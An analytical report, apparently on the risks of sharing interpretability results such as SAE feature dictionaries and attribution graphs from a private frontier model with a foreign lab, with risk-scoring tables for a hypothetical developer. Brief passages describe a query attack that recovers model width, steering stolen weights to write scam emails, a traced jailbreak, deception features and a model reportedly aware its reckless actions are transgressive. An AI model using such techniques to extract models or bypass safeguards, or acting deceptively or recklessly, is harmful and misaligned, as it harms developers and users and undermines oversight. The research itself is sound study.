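Subtracting the first total from the second removes $N$, because the model costs the same to run in both cases. The difference is 0.72 × 10²¹, which equals 12 × $d$ × 3 million × 1 billion, so $d$ is 20,000. Putting that back into the formula gives an $N$ of 400 billion. The lab abroad now knows the width and the size of a model that Northlake has never described. If the model has a standard design, with about $12d^2$ parameters in each layer, it has roughly 83 layers. (If it is a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation gives only the number of parameters in use for each token.)

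Removing the units, as Templeton and colleagues did in some of their plots, wouldn't be enough to hide the model's size. If Northlake labelled the smaller run 1 and the larger one 1.69, a reader could still work out that $N$ is about 20 million times $d$. Someone who guessed a width between 16,000 and 24,000 would estimate 320 to 480 billion parameters, which is fairly close to the true number.

It would be better to leave out the cost of running the model and count only the cost of training the SAEs, again relative to the smaller one. The larger SAE has four times as many features, so training it would cost four times as much for any model. The other lab could still see how quickly the error falls as the SAE grows, which is what it needs for planning.

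### Scoring protocols, failures and summaries

These scores are judgements, like those for the other categories. The two columns headed "gain" give the counterfactual gain.

| Output | Leakage | Capability transfer | Could it weaken safeguards? | Gain from what leaks | Gain from what transfers | Competitive risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of interpretability tools | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
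| Auditing games on open models | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Failed safety method, open model | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Failed training method, open model | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Failed safeguard, private model | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Review of published findings | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
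| Unpublished rate of a behaviour in a private model | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Error against total computing power, private model | Medium | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |

Tests of interpretability tools score medium for capability transfer because better SAEs might help with training experiments like the Qwen team's, but most capable labs already have such tests. Tests of dangerous abilities score medium for leakage because offering one can hint at what the developer's models can do. They would score high for capability transfer if they came with an elicitation recipe that a rival could use unchanged.

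The last two rows have the same overall score, but sending the graph is clearly worse. Together with the model's published results, the number of parameters would help a rival decide how large a model to build, while the rate of a behaviour such as suspecting a test would not. The rate's score would also drop to low as soon as the developer published the rate.

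## What would a frontier model's feature dictionary tell a rival?

What a feature dictionary gives away depends heavily on which parts the developer releases, from a count of its features up to the trained SAE itself. The full file looks far more dangerous to share than the two points on a graph that were enough to reveal the size of Northlake's model, because it contains billions of numbers computed from a private model.

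### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest SAE were never active, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Only about 12 million of the largest SAE's 34 million features were therefore active in that sample. Claude probably has far more features, since the researchers think they may be orders of magnitude short of finding them all.

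The larger dictionaries divided topics more finely. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Some features were abstract. One responds to mistakes in Python, C and Scheme code but not to typos in English, and when the researchers strengthened it, Claude reported an error in code that had none. Another responds to functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function.

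Anthropic published labels, example passages, the strength of each feature on each token of those passages, and maps of which features have similar directions. The Alcatraz feature, for example, is close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Anthropic kept the encoder and the vectors private. The simplified tokenizer was probably a precaution too, because a display with one value per token shows where the tokenizer splits words.

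### What have developers released since?

About two weeks later, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announced a dictionary of 16 million features. OpenAI released trained SAEs for GPT-2 small, an old open model, but for GPT-4 it offered only a website for viewing features. The technical paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), describes the dictionary openly but limits what it reveals about GPT-4. It reports that the SAE was trained on 40 billion tokens, using activations from five-sixths of the way through the model.

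The paper also explains how to avoid inactive features. Gao and colleagues found that, without precautions, up to 90% of features became inactive in some tests. They added a second loss, which trains inactive features to account for whatever the active ones miss, and initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Only 7% of the features in the GPT-4 dictionary were inactive. Two years later, *Qwen-Scope* used the second loss with the same weight of 1/32 and had almost no inactive features. A Chinese lab was able to use an American lab's method even though the GPT-4 dictionary stayed private.

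OpenAI has continued to describe selected features, including a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o that it reported in 2025. Its *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes another, which GPT-5 labelled "instructional explanatory content". Strengthening this feature almost eliminated misbehaviour in models that had become broadly misaligned. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) presents a method for finding the features behind such behaviour.

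Google and Alibaba have released whole dictionaries for open models. None of these companies appears to have published the full set of vectors for a private frontier model. American and Chinese developers seem to follow the same practice, although no agreement requires it.

### Six steps of release

Suppose Northlake also has an older private model, whose activations are 8,192 numbers long. Northlake trains a dictionary of one million features on the middle layer, using text similar to the model's training data, and nearly all the features work. The table shows what a lab abroad would learn from each part.

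| What Northlake sends | Clues to the model's size | Clues to its training data | Clues to its abilities | Use without the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | Almost none | None | None | None |
| Labels | None | Which topics are common | Topics the model represents | A list of concepts to look for |
| Example texts | None | Actual passages, if Northlake uses its own data | A more exact version of the labels | Test sentences |
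| Activation values | None | Where the tokenizer splits words | Which distinctions the model makes | Training examples for probes |
| Decoder vectors | Width | Very few | Which concepts the model treats as similar | Very little |
| Encoder and training details | Width, and perhaps the number of parameters | The mixture of text | Few | A recipe for making dictionaries |

### Counts and labels

The number of features is mostly Northlake's choice. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need more features to reach the same reconstruction error. The number and the error together might therefore hint at a model's size, but only to a rival that knew how the error changes for related models.

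The number of features isn't a reliable count of the concepts in a model either. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers concepts that vary continuously, like a position on a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by dividing the circle into ever smaller arcs, each with its own feature. In one simulation with a single concept of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts, because nearly all the other features went to that one. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models.

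Labels reveal more, because a dictionary tends to cover the most common concepts first. Templeton and colleagues looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and measured how often each name appeared in text like the SAE's training data. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one mention per $A$ tokens, where $A$ is the number of working features. If a model trained on $T$ tokens of similar text, a concept near this threshold would have appeared about

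$$M \approx \frac{T}{A}$$

times in its training data.

Suppose one of Northlake's labels is "cavitation damage on ferry propellers". With a million working features, the threshold is about one mention per million tokens. If the model trained on 10 trillion tokens, its data would include about 10 million mentions, many more than the public web is likely to contain. A rival might conclude that Northlake had bought maintenance records from ferry companies. Most developers also keep their data mixture secret, but a rival could make a rough guess at Northlake's by counting the labels on each subject.

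Both inferences are shaky. The rule is based on single words such as "lead", and some rarer concepts get features anyway. The rule also depends on the text used to train the SAE. Anthropic used text very similar to Claude's training data, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which of the two determined the features. If Northlake had added extra shipping manuals when it trained the SAE, the propeller feature might not be evidence of what is in the model's own data.

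Northlake could prevent most of this leakage by training the SAE on public text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this for chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, using the public FineWeb-Edu collection. Google and Alibaba used private text for their dictionaries of open models. They evidently accepted whatever clues those dictionaries contain, although they might be more cautious with their best private models. But a dictionary trained on public text may miss features that matter mainly in the developer's own data.

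### Example texts and activation values

Example texts can leak much more than labels. Templeton and colleagues chose their examples from the 20 passages that activated each feature most strongly. If Northlake sent 20 passages of 50 tokens for each of a million features, it would be sending up to a billion tokens. The rival would get a large sample of Northlake's training data, already sorted by topic, if the passages came from that data. They would add little to the labels if Northlake took them from public collections, as Anthropic did.

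Activation values show how strongly each feature responds to each token. A rival can use them without Northlake's model. It would run the same public passages through its own model and train a linear probe to predict Northlake's values, to get a detector for the same concept. For a feature such as deception, these values may be the most helpful part of a dictionary to share. The rival's safety team would get graded examples instead of a one-line label, and Northlake wouldn't have to send any vectors.

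Values for the whole dictionary could also help a rival make its own model more capable. Developers often train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers, and a rival could try to make its model imitate Northlake's feature values as well. This is speculative, and it would probably require values for a very large amount of ordinary text, since 20 unusual passages per feature would give a distorted picture of how the model works.

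### Vectors, encoder and training details

The decoder file has one vector of 8,192 numbers for each of the 1,000,000 features, or about 8.2 billion numbers in total. Anyone who opens it can learn the model's width by counting the numbers in one vector. They may also be able to work out the width from the file size alone. At two bytes per number, the file takes up 16.384 billion bytes, and dividing by two and then by a million gives 8,192.

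Width is a weak clue to a model's size. LLaMA 65B, an open model with 65 billion parameters, also has a width of 8,192. A standard model of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ parameters per layer, or roughly 805 million at this width. If Northlake sent one dictionary per layer, 80 in total, the rival would estimate that the model has 64 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models don't follow this rule. The models in *Qwen-Scope* with a width of 2,048 range from 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters.

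Leaving out the vectors doesn't always hide the width. Suppose Northlake published only a precise table of the similarities between every pair of 10,000 features. The rival could calculate the table's rank, which is the number of independent dimensions needed to produce it, and get the width, 8,192. Anthropic's maps and short lists of neighbouring features contain far too little information for this.

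Northlake's encoder would be another 8.2 billion numbers, which are no use to a rival without activations from Northlake's model. The description of how Northlake trained it could reveal more. It might give the total computing power, from which the rival could calculate the number of parameters, or the proportions of code, books and web pages in the text.

Even a minor setting can reveal a model's width. Gao and colleagues set the number of inactive features used in their second loss to a power of two close to half the model's width. For GPT-2 small, whose width is 768, they used 512. If Northlake followed their advice and reported a setting of 4,096, a reader would guess that its model was about 8,000 wide.

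### Could a rival learn as much by querying the model?

If the model is on sale, a rival can already query it, and in 2024 queries were enough to find the width of some leading models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needed only ordinary customer access. For less than $20, the attack recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and confirmed their widths of 1,024 and 2,048. It also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $200.

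At that time, publishing such a model's vectors would have revealed little about its width that a determined rival couldn't buy. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive. How much publication would add to a rival's knowledge of a model's width therefore depends partly on what the developer's service currently reveals, which a security team can check before a release.

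Querying a model is also a better way to find out what it knows about a topic than reading its feature dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, yet Claude could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many areas. A rival that treated missing features as missing knowledge would underestimate what Claude knows.

A dictionary does give a rival some advantages over talking to the model. The rival can browse the labels and notice a subject it would never have thought to ask about, such as ferry propellers, or find topics that the model refuses to discuss. The dictionary also reveals much more about the mixture of the training data. If the developer hasn't released the model, the rival can't query it at all, so almost everything in the dictionary would be new.

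### Are dictionaries high risk?

The best reason to treat a dictionary as high risk is that a rival could combine the facts it reveals. A rival with labelled dictionaries for every layer would know the model's width and depth, could estimate its size, and would have some idea of its training data. Each fact may be fairly harmless alone, but together they would help the rival decide what to build and which data to buy.

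The developer also can't take a dictionary back. If someone later steals the model's weights, or the developer releases them, anyone who has them can use the dictionary's vectors to steer the model. Templeton and colleagues strengthened a feature for scam emails, and Claude wrote one, which it would normally have refused to do. A thief could also get this result by retraining the model, so the dictionary would mostly save time.

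Until the rival has the weights, it can't use the dictionary's vectors to steer the model, because it has no activations to add them to and no later layers to process the result. It might try to translate the vectors into directions in its own model, but that would work only if the two models represent concepts in similar ways.

The dictionary also leaves out most of what makes a model strong. Any lab could choose a width of 8,192, and doing so wouldn't make its model better. The vectors don't contain the order in which the model saw its data, the tasks used in reinforcement learning, or the engineering that kept thousands of chips working. OpenAI points out that finding features at one place in a model doesn't explain how the model computes them or uses them later. It thinks a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. Templeton and colleagues expected that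 finding every feature of Claude 3 Sonnet with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

The argument for high risk is therefore convincing for the training data and fairly weak for the vectors. It still made sense for Anthropic to keep its vectors private when it published labels and examples, because withholding them hid Claude's width and hindered other researchers very little.

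### Scores for each step

These judgements assume a private frontier model that customers can query, and an SAE trained on text similar to the model's training data. Each row covers one part of the dictionary on its own, and "gain" again means counterfactual gain.

| Part of the dictionary | Leakage | Capability transfer | Could it weaken safeguards? | Gain from what leaks | Gain from what transfers | Competitive risk |
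|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | Low | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Labels | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Example texts, public | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Example texts, training data | High | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Activation values on public text | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Decoder vectors | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
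| Encoder and training details | High | Medium | Medium | High | Low | High |

Public example texts get the same scores as labels because a rival could read the passages and write the labels itself. The encoder scores high only because of the details that come with it. If Northlake trained the SAE on public text and left out the total computing power, the encoder's score would fall to medium. The labels' score would fall to low, because they would then reveal little about Northlake's own data.

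If the other lab only wanted to study which features are similar, Northlake could also lower the score for the vectors by multiplying them all by the same secret random matrix, shortening each from 8,192 numbers to 2,000. The similarities would typically change by about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. The rival would learn only that the model is at least 2,000 wide, and the shortened vectors would be very hard to use as controls even if it later obtained the weights.

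## What would a detailed circuit map tell a rival?

A feature dictionary is a list of a model's parts. A rival can learn from it that Claude has a feature for Texas, but not when Claude uses the feature or what the feature affects. A circuit map adds the connections between features, so it comes closer to explaining how a private model gets its answers. It is less obvious whether the map would also help a rival build a model that can do the same things.

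### How researchers make an attribution graph

The most detailed published maps of a private model are probably the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to make one.

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder on the model. Each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the output of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.
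2. They build a replacement model, in which the transcoder's predictions take the place of the MLP blocks.
3. They choose one prompt and freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) as they were when the original model read it. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction was wrong, so the replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.
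4. They calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers each later feature and the final answer.
5. They remove features and links that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and costs about 20% of the explanation. They then group similar features by hand.
6. They test the graph by changing features in the original model.

Without error terms, the replacement for a smaller research model produced the same next token as the original on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

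Freezing the attention patterns makes the fourth step simple, because the input to each feature is then a plain sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

Here $h_t$ is the total input to feature $t$, $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the link between them on this prompt. Each arrow in the graph represents one term of the sum.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. With invented numbers, the graph might have these arrows:

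| Arrow | Strength × weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 3.0 × 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Error term → Texas | | 0.2 |
| Texas → Austin | 2.0 × 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Dallas → Austin | 3.0 × 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Say a capital → Austin | 2.0 × 0.6 | 1.2 |

The Texas feature has a strength of 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0, and the Austin feature has a strength of 3.5. If researchers switch off Dallas, the graph predicts that Texas will fall to 0.2 and Austin to 1.4. Of the 2.1 that Austin loses, 1.8 came through Texas and 0.3 came through a path that skips Texas, so this imaginary model computes the answer mostly in two steps.

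### Two-step recall and planned rhymes

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found both the two-step route and the shortcut in Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named the capitals of other states, and when they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it named something that wasn't a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find the California features. When they substituted these for the Texas features on the original prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't have produced that answer, so the Texas step is almost certainly real.

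The researchers also traced how Haiku's planned rhyme for "grab it" shapes the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features are active at the line break and promote features for comparisons, which help produce the words "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the rest of the line as well as the rhyme. In a random sample of 25 other poems, injecting a planned word, either "rabbit" or "green", made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed some plans.

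These are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even the good graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does.

### Explaining where the model looks

Many of the failures come from freezing attention. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the original kind of graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why Haiku attended to it.

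Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. An attention head, one of the units that move information between tokens, gives each earlier token a score. The score depends on the activation at the current token and the activation at the earlier one. If an SAE splits the first into features $u_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the second into features $v_j$ with strengths $b_j$, the main part of the score is

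$$\sum_i \sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\big(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,v_j\big)$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. Researchers can therefore list the pairs of features that did most to attract the head's attention.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the list shows two steps. Some heads first copy onto "Sally" the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", later heads look for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues hid the copied information from the later heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead.

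The method also better explained how Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. In effect, the old graph showed Haiku answering B because of the letter B. The new one shows "correct answer" features on the text of option B, which attract the attention heads that retrieve the letter. Moving these features to a wrong option changed Haiku's answer. The method still doesn't easily explain why a head ignored the other tokens, because several tokens compete for its attention and researchers must look for suppressing effects by hand.

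### Circuit maps of newer models

By 2026, Anthropic was using attribution graphs to investigate faults before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a software tool answered a maths problem with 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported that the tool had returned 491. Features linked to deception were active, so the researchers suspected a deliberate lie.

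The graph suggested a more innocent explanation. Claude had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, it attended to both the tool's result and its own earlier answer, and it reported the earlier answer. Features for deception and mistakes became active after Claude wrote the number, which suggests that it then registered the mismatch.

Anthropic published this graph only as a schematic with a few labelled boxes. For Haiku, it had published interactive graphs with individual features, and had shown the special tokens that Claude's tokenizer uses for capital letters. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model from June 2026, has an even briefer summary. In it, Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Anthropic may be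 giving less detail because it is more cautious about stronger models, or just because a system card has little room for interactive graphs.

The most detailed recent study of a single behaviour still concerns Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. Haiku adds up token lengths and represents the running count as a position on a curve. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to help predict the line break. This account is detailed enough to be a good test of how much a rival could do with such a map.

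### Can a rival copy what it understands?

A circuit map could give a rival evidence that a model has an ability, describe the procedure behind it, or show how to train another model to use that procedure. Published maps support some of these much better than others.

Evidence of an ability mostly comes from the prompt and the answer, which appear on any map. If the model is on sale, a rival can get the same evidence by typing in the prompt. A map reveals more when the ability can't be seen from outside. For example, no customer could have known that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The risk is greater with an unreleased model, because a map's title alone could reveal an ability the developer hasn't announced.

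Circuit maps are most useful when they explain procedures. For example, Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is about 92. Another has a "lookup table" feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it determines that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one. A rival would therefore learn something from the map that it couldn't have learned by asking the model.

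But the rival should treat that explanation as a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs' predictions with the effects of switching off features in the real model, and found a correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the change and much worse further on. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tried the method on GPT-2 small, where researchers had already worked out how the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The transcoder found relevant features, but some of the most influential ones favoured large numbers whatever the starting year, while the neurons in the earlier account clearly depended on that year. A rival can't be sure that a map of Claude is right if two careful methods disagree about a small open model.

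The maps contain very little about how to train a procedure into another model. Haiku's method of addition emerged in training without anyone at Anthropic designing it, and a map describes training no better than a feature dictionary does. Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question how planning emerges during training or as models get larger. A rival that wanted a model to plan its rhymes would probably train a bigger model on more text, which it would have done without the maps.

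Copying the model's answers would also be much easier than copying its circuits. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic didn't disclose Mythos 5's architecture, parameter count, training data or methods. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has classifiers that flag requests about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. These precautions protect training methods and outputs, which a competitor would probably want most.

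### Maps of failures

A map of a failure is more likely to help with training than a map of a success, because it can suggest what to fix. Lindsey and colleagues mention earlier research on why models get two-step questions wrong. Sometimes the second step happens too late in the model, after the layers that could have looked up the answer. The researchers who found this used their account of the circuit to propose a change to the model's design, which would give earlier layers access to information from later ones.

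Haiku's hallucinations (confident false answers) are another example. Features for being unable to answer are active in Haiku by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. In one case Haiku recognised a researcher's name, which seems to have suppressed the default, and then named a paper that the researcher hadn't written. A rival could respond by training its model on questions about obscure details of well-known people, with "I don't know" as the right answer. A competent lab might think of this without the map, but the map gives it a reason to try this first.

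Explanations of attention deserve similar care. An earlier account of induction heads, which do much the same job as the heads that found Aunt Sally, helped Fu and colleagues design the H3 layer. Kamath and colleagues' account is more precise, so it could plausibly be more useful to someone designing a form of attention that needs less compute.

Some failures concern safeguards, such as a jailbreak traced by Lindsey and colleagues in which Haiku didn't detect that a disguised request was harmful until it had started to answer. They ask whether wording that resembles harmless requests generally works as a trick. Anyone with a customer account could test this, so the developer should fix the weakness before sharing the result, as with a failed detector.

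### From one prompt to a whole model

The Dallas graph explains one answer. Lindsey and colleagues say an experienced person can often spot the main mechanism in such a graph in under ten minutes and can usually understand the overall picture in one or two hours.

A map of a whole behaviour covers every prompt of one kind. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and studied prompt-independent links between features, of which there were 2,931 in the smaller research model. The map shows which lookup features feed which answers, so a reader can predict how the model will handle sums that no individual graph covers.

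They also give a reason to expect lookup features in other models. Suppose a single feature reads two numbers directly, and its input is the sum of a contribution from each. Then

$$h(1{+}4) + h(2{+}3) = h(1{+}3) + h(2{+}4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It therefore can't recognise only sums of five, and the model needs a step in between. A rival's model faces the same constraint and has probably found some way round it already.

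Researchers elsewhere have started to repeat the work on line breaks. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies a similar analysis to open models. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for the same kind of curve in Gemma and Qwen models and found it on some counting tasks but not others. A rival can therefore learn a good deal about such behaviours without a map of Claude, though it can't be certain that Claude works the same way.

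Nobody seems to have a readable map of a whole model. A model with 30 million features has about 450 trillion possible pairs of features. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest links between features are meaningless, because the two features are never active together. Giving more weight to pairs that are often active together made the results clearer, but it hides cases where one feature consistently suppresses another. The links also leave out most of what attention does.

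Automation could make larger maps practical. At an hour and a half per graph, one person would need more than seven years to study 10,000 prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a pipeline in which language models group and label the features, and demonstrates a broad search for interesting graphs. This work is an early step, since it used one model and 15 reference graphs, and the grouping ignores where features are in the model.

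Knowing the connections between features would also make a feature dictionary more useful. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that a feature's links to later features predict whether changing it will alter the model's behaviour. A safety team could use those links to decide which of several million features to check, and someone with stolen weights could use them to find the features worth suppressing.

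### Are today's maps too partial to matter?

A developer could reasonably object that this worry is premature. Researchers can explain only about a quarter of the prompts they try. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace why Haiku refused. They also wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Haiku is also now two years old, so even a perfect copy would be a weak model by current standards.

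The objection is convincing for maps of individual prompts, but it is a poor basis for a permanent rule because the maps are becoming more complete. Researchers filled a large part of the attention gap within four months, and automated labelling may soon remove much of the manual work. A developer that gets used to publishing crude maps may not notice when they become detailed.

The risk also won't grow evenly as a map becomes more complete. A more complete map gives only slightly better evidence of what a model can do, and a steadily better explanation of how it does it. But the map could remain almost useless for building a competing model until it is nearly complete, and then become extremely useful. A replacement model already works if it keeps the original's attention layers. If researchers accurately replaced those layers too, the whole-model map would amount to a copy of the model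 in another form. A rival could run that copy without knowing how to train the model.

The safety benefits also depend on how complete the map is. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model with their present methods would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe. A rival state would want a much fuller map before it felt reassured, and the developer would have more to lose by sharing that map.

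### Scores for circuit maps

These scores are judgements, and "gain" means what a rival would get from the map that it wouldn't otherwise have. All the maps are of private frontier models, and customers can already use every model except the one in the second row.

| Map | Leakage | Capability transfer | Could it weaken safeguards? | Gain from what leaks | Gain from what transfers | Competitive risk |
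|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, familiar ability | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| One prompt, unannounced ability | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| A whole harmless behaviour | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| A safeguard that still has the weakness | Medium | Low | High | High | Low | Medium |
| A whole model, with today's methods | High | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
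| A whole model, nearly complete | High | High | High | High | High | High |

The first row covers maps like the Dallas graph. It scores low on gain because anyone can see that Claude knows state capitals, and researchers have already found a similar route in an open Gemma model. The score would rise to medium if the map explained a failure that other labs were struggling to fix.

The whole-model map scores high even with today's methods because sharing it would mean sending either the transcoder's vectors, from which a rival could calculate the links, or a table of links large enough to reveal much of the same information. Either would describe much of the model's workings at every layer. Northlake could lower the risk by sending only the links for one harmless behaviour, such as addition, with labels in place of vectors.

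## Does it matter that different models learn similar features?

Similarity between models can make a result safer or riskier to share, depending on what the models have in common. A rival would learn little from a map of how Claude adds two numbers if the rival's own model adds them in the same way. But the rival could also use the map more easily, because anything it learned about Claude would probably be true of its own model too.

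### Three kinds of universality

Researchers call this similarity universality. The word covers at least three claims, and some may be true while others are false.

- Models learn the same concepts. If Claude has a feature for sarcastic praise, Qwen has one too.
- Their feature spaces match after a simple mapping. A single fixed calculation, such as a rotation, turns Claude's direction for any concept into Qwen's direction for it.
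- They compute with the same circuits. Both models get from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas.

Barez and colleagues call it "weak universality" when models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, and "strong universality" when their representations converge as well. They expect detailed insights to transfer between models more readily if strong universality holds. Two models could represent a question in the same way but answer it by different methods, so this section ends with separate scores for the two kinds of universality.

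Models can also represent the same concept in different layers. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that handle computer code, distinguishes the concepts that models share from differences in the layers where those concepts appear. A rival that searched its own model for a feature only at the depth where Claude has it could easily miss the feature.

### Comparing two dictionaries

The features in an SAE's dictionary have no natural order, so feature 500 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 500 in another. To compare two dictionaries of the same model, researchers measure the cosine similarity between feature vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In one-to-one matching, an algorithm pairs each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other to maximize total similarity. A pair usually counts as a match only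 if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7.

Cosines are misleading when the dictionaries come from different models, as a small invented example shows.

| Feature | Direction in model A | Direction in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Coffee | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Milk | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

Model B's directions are model A's rotated by 90 degrees. The two models' directions for tea therefore have a cosine of 0, as do those for coffee and for milk, while A's direction for milk is the same as B's for tea. Within both models, though, the cosine is 0.6 between tea and coffee, 0.8 between coffee and milk, and 0 between tea and milk. Whole-space comparison uses these relations rather than the coordinates, so it would show that the two spaces have the same shape.

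Researchers still need to know which feature in model A corresponds to which feature in model B. They usually run the same text through both models and pair the features that are active on the same tokens.

### How repeatable is one model's dictionary?

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn different features even when they are trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, with the same text in the same order. They changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting values. Only 42% of the roughly 32,000 features matched. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% matched.

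Training more SAEs raised the share of matched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had a clear meaning, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

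The amount of training data matters a great deal too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. These are their results for one SAE design on Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters:

| Training tokens | Features with a consistent partner | Strict matches |
|---|---|---|
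| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

A feature has a consistent partner if its encoder and decoder vectors, matched separately, both match the same feature in the larger run. A strict match also requires both cosines to be at least 0.7. The looser measure is a poor guide to meaning. With another SAE design, it paired a feature for cancer and other medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code. The SAEs trained on less data still reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the largest one, so two dictionaries can perform similarly with mostly different features.

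In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. Most features reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and predicting text. The unstable ones were rarer and often responded to fragments of words or punctuation.

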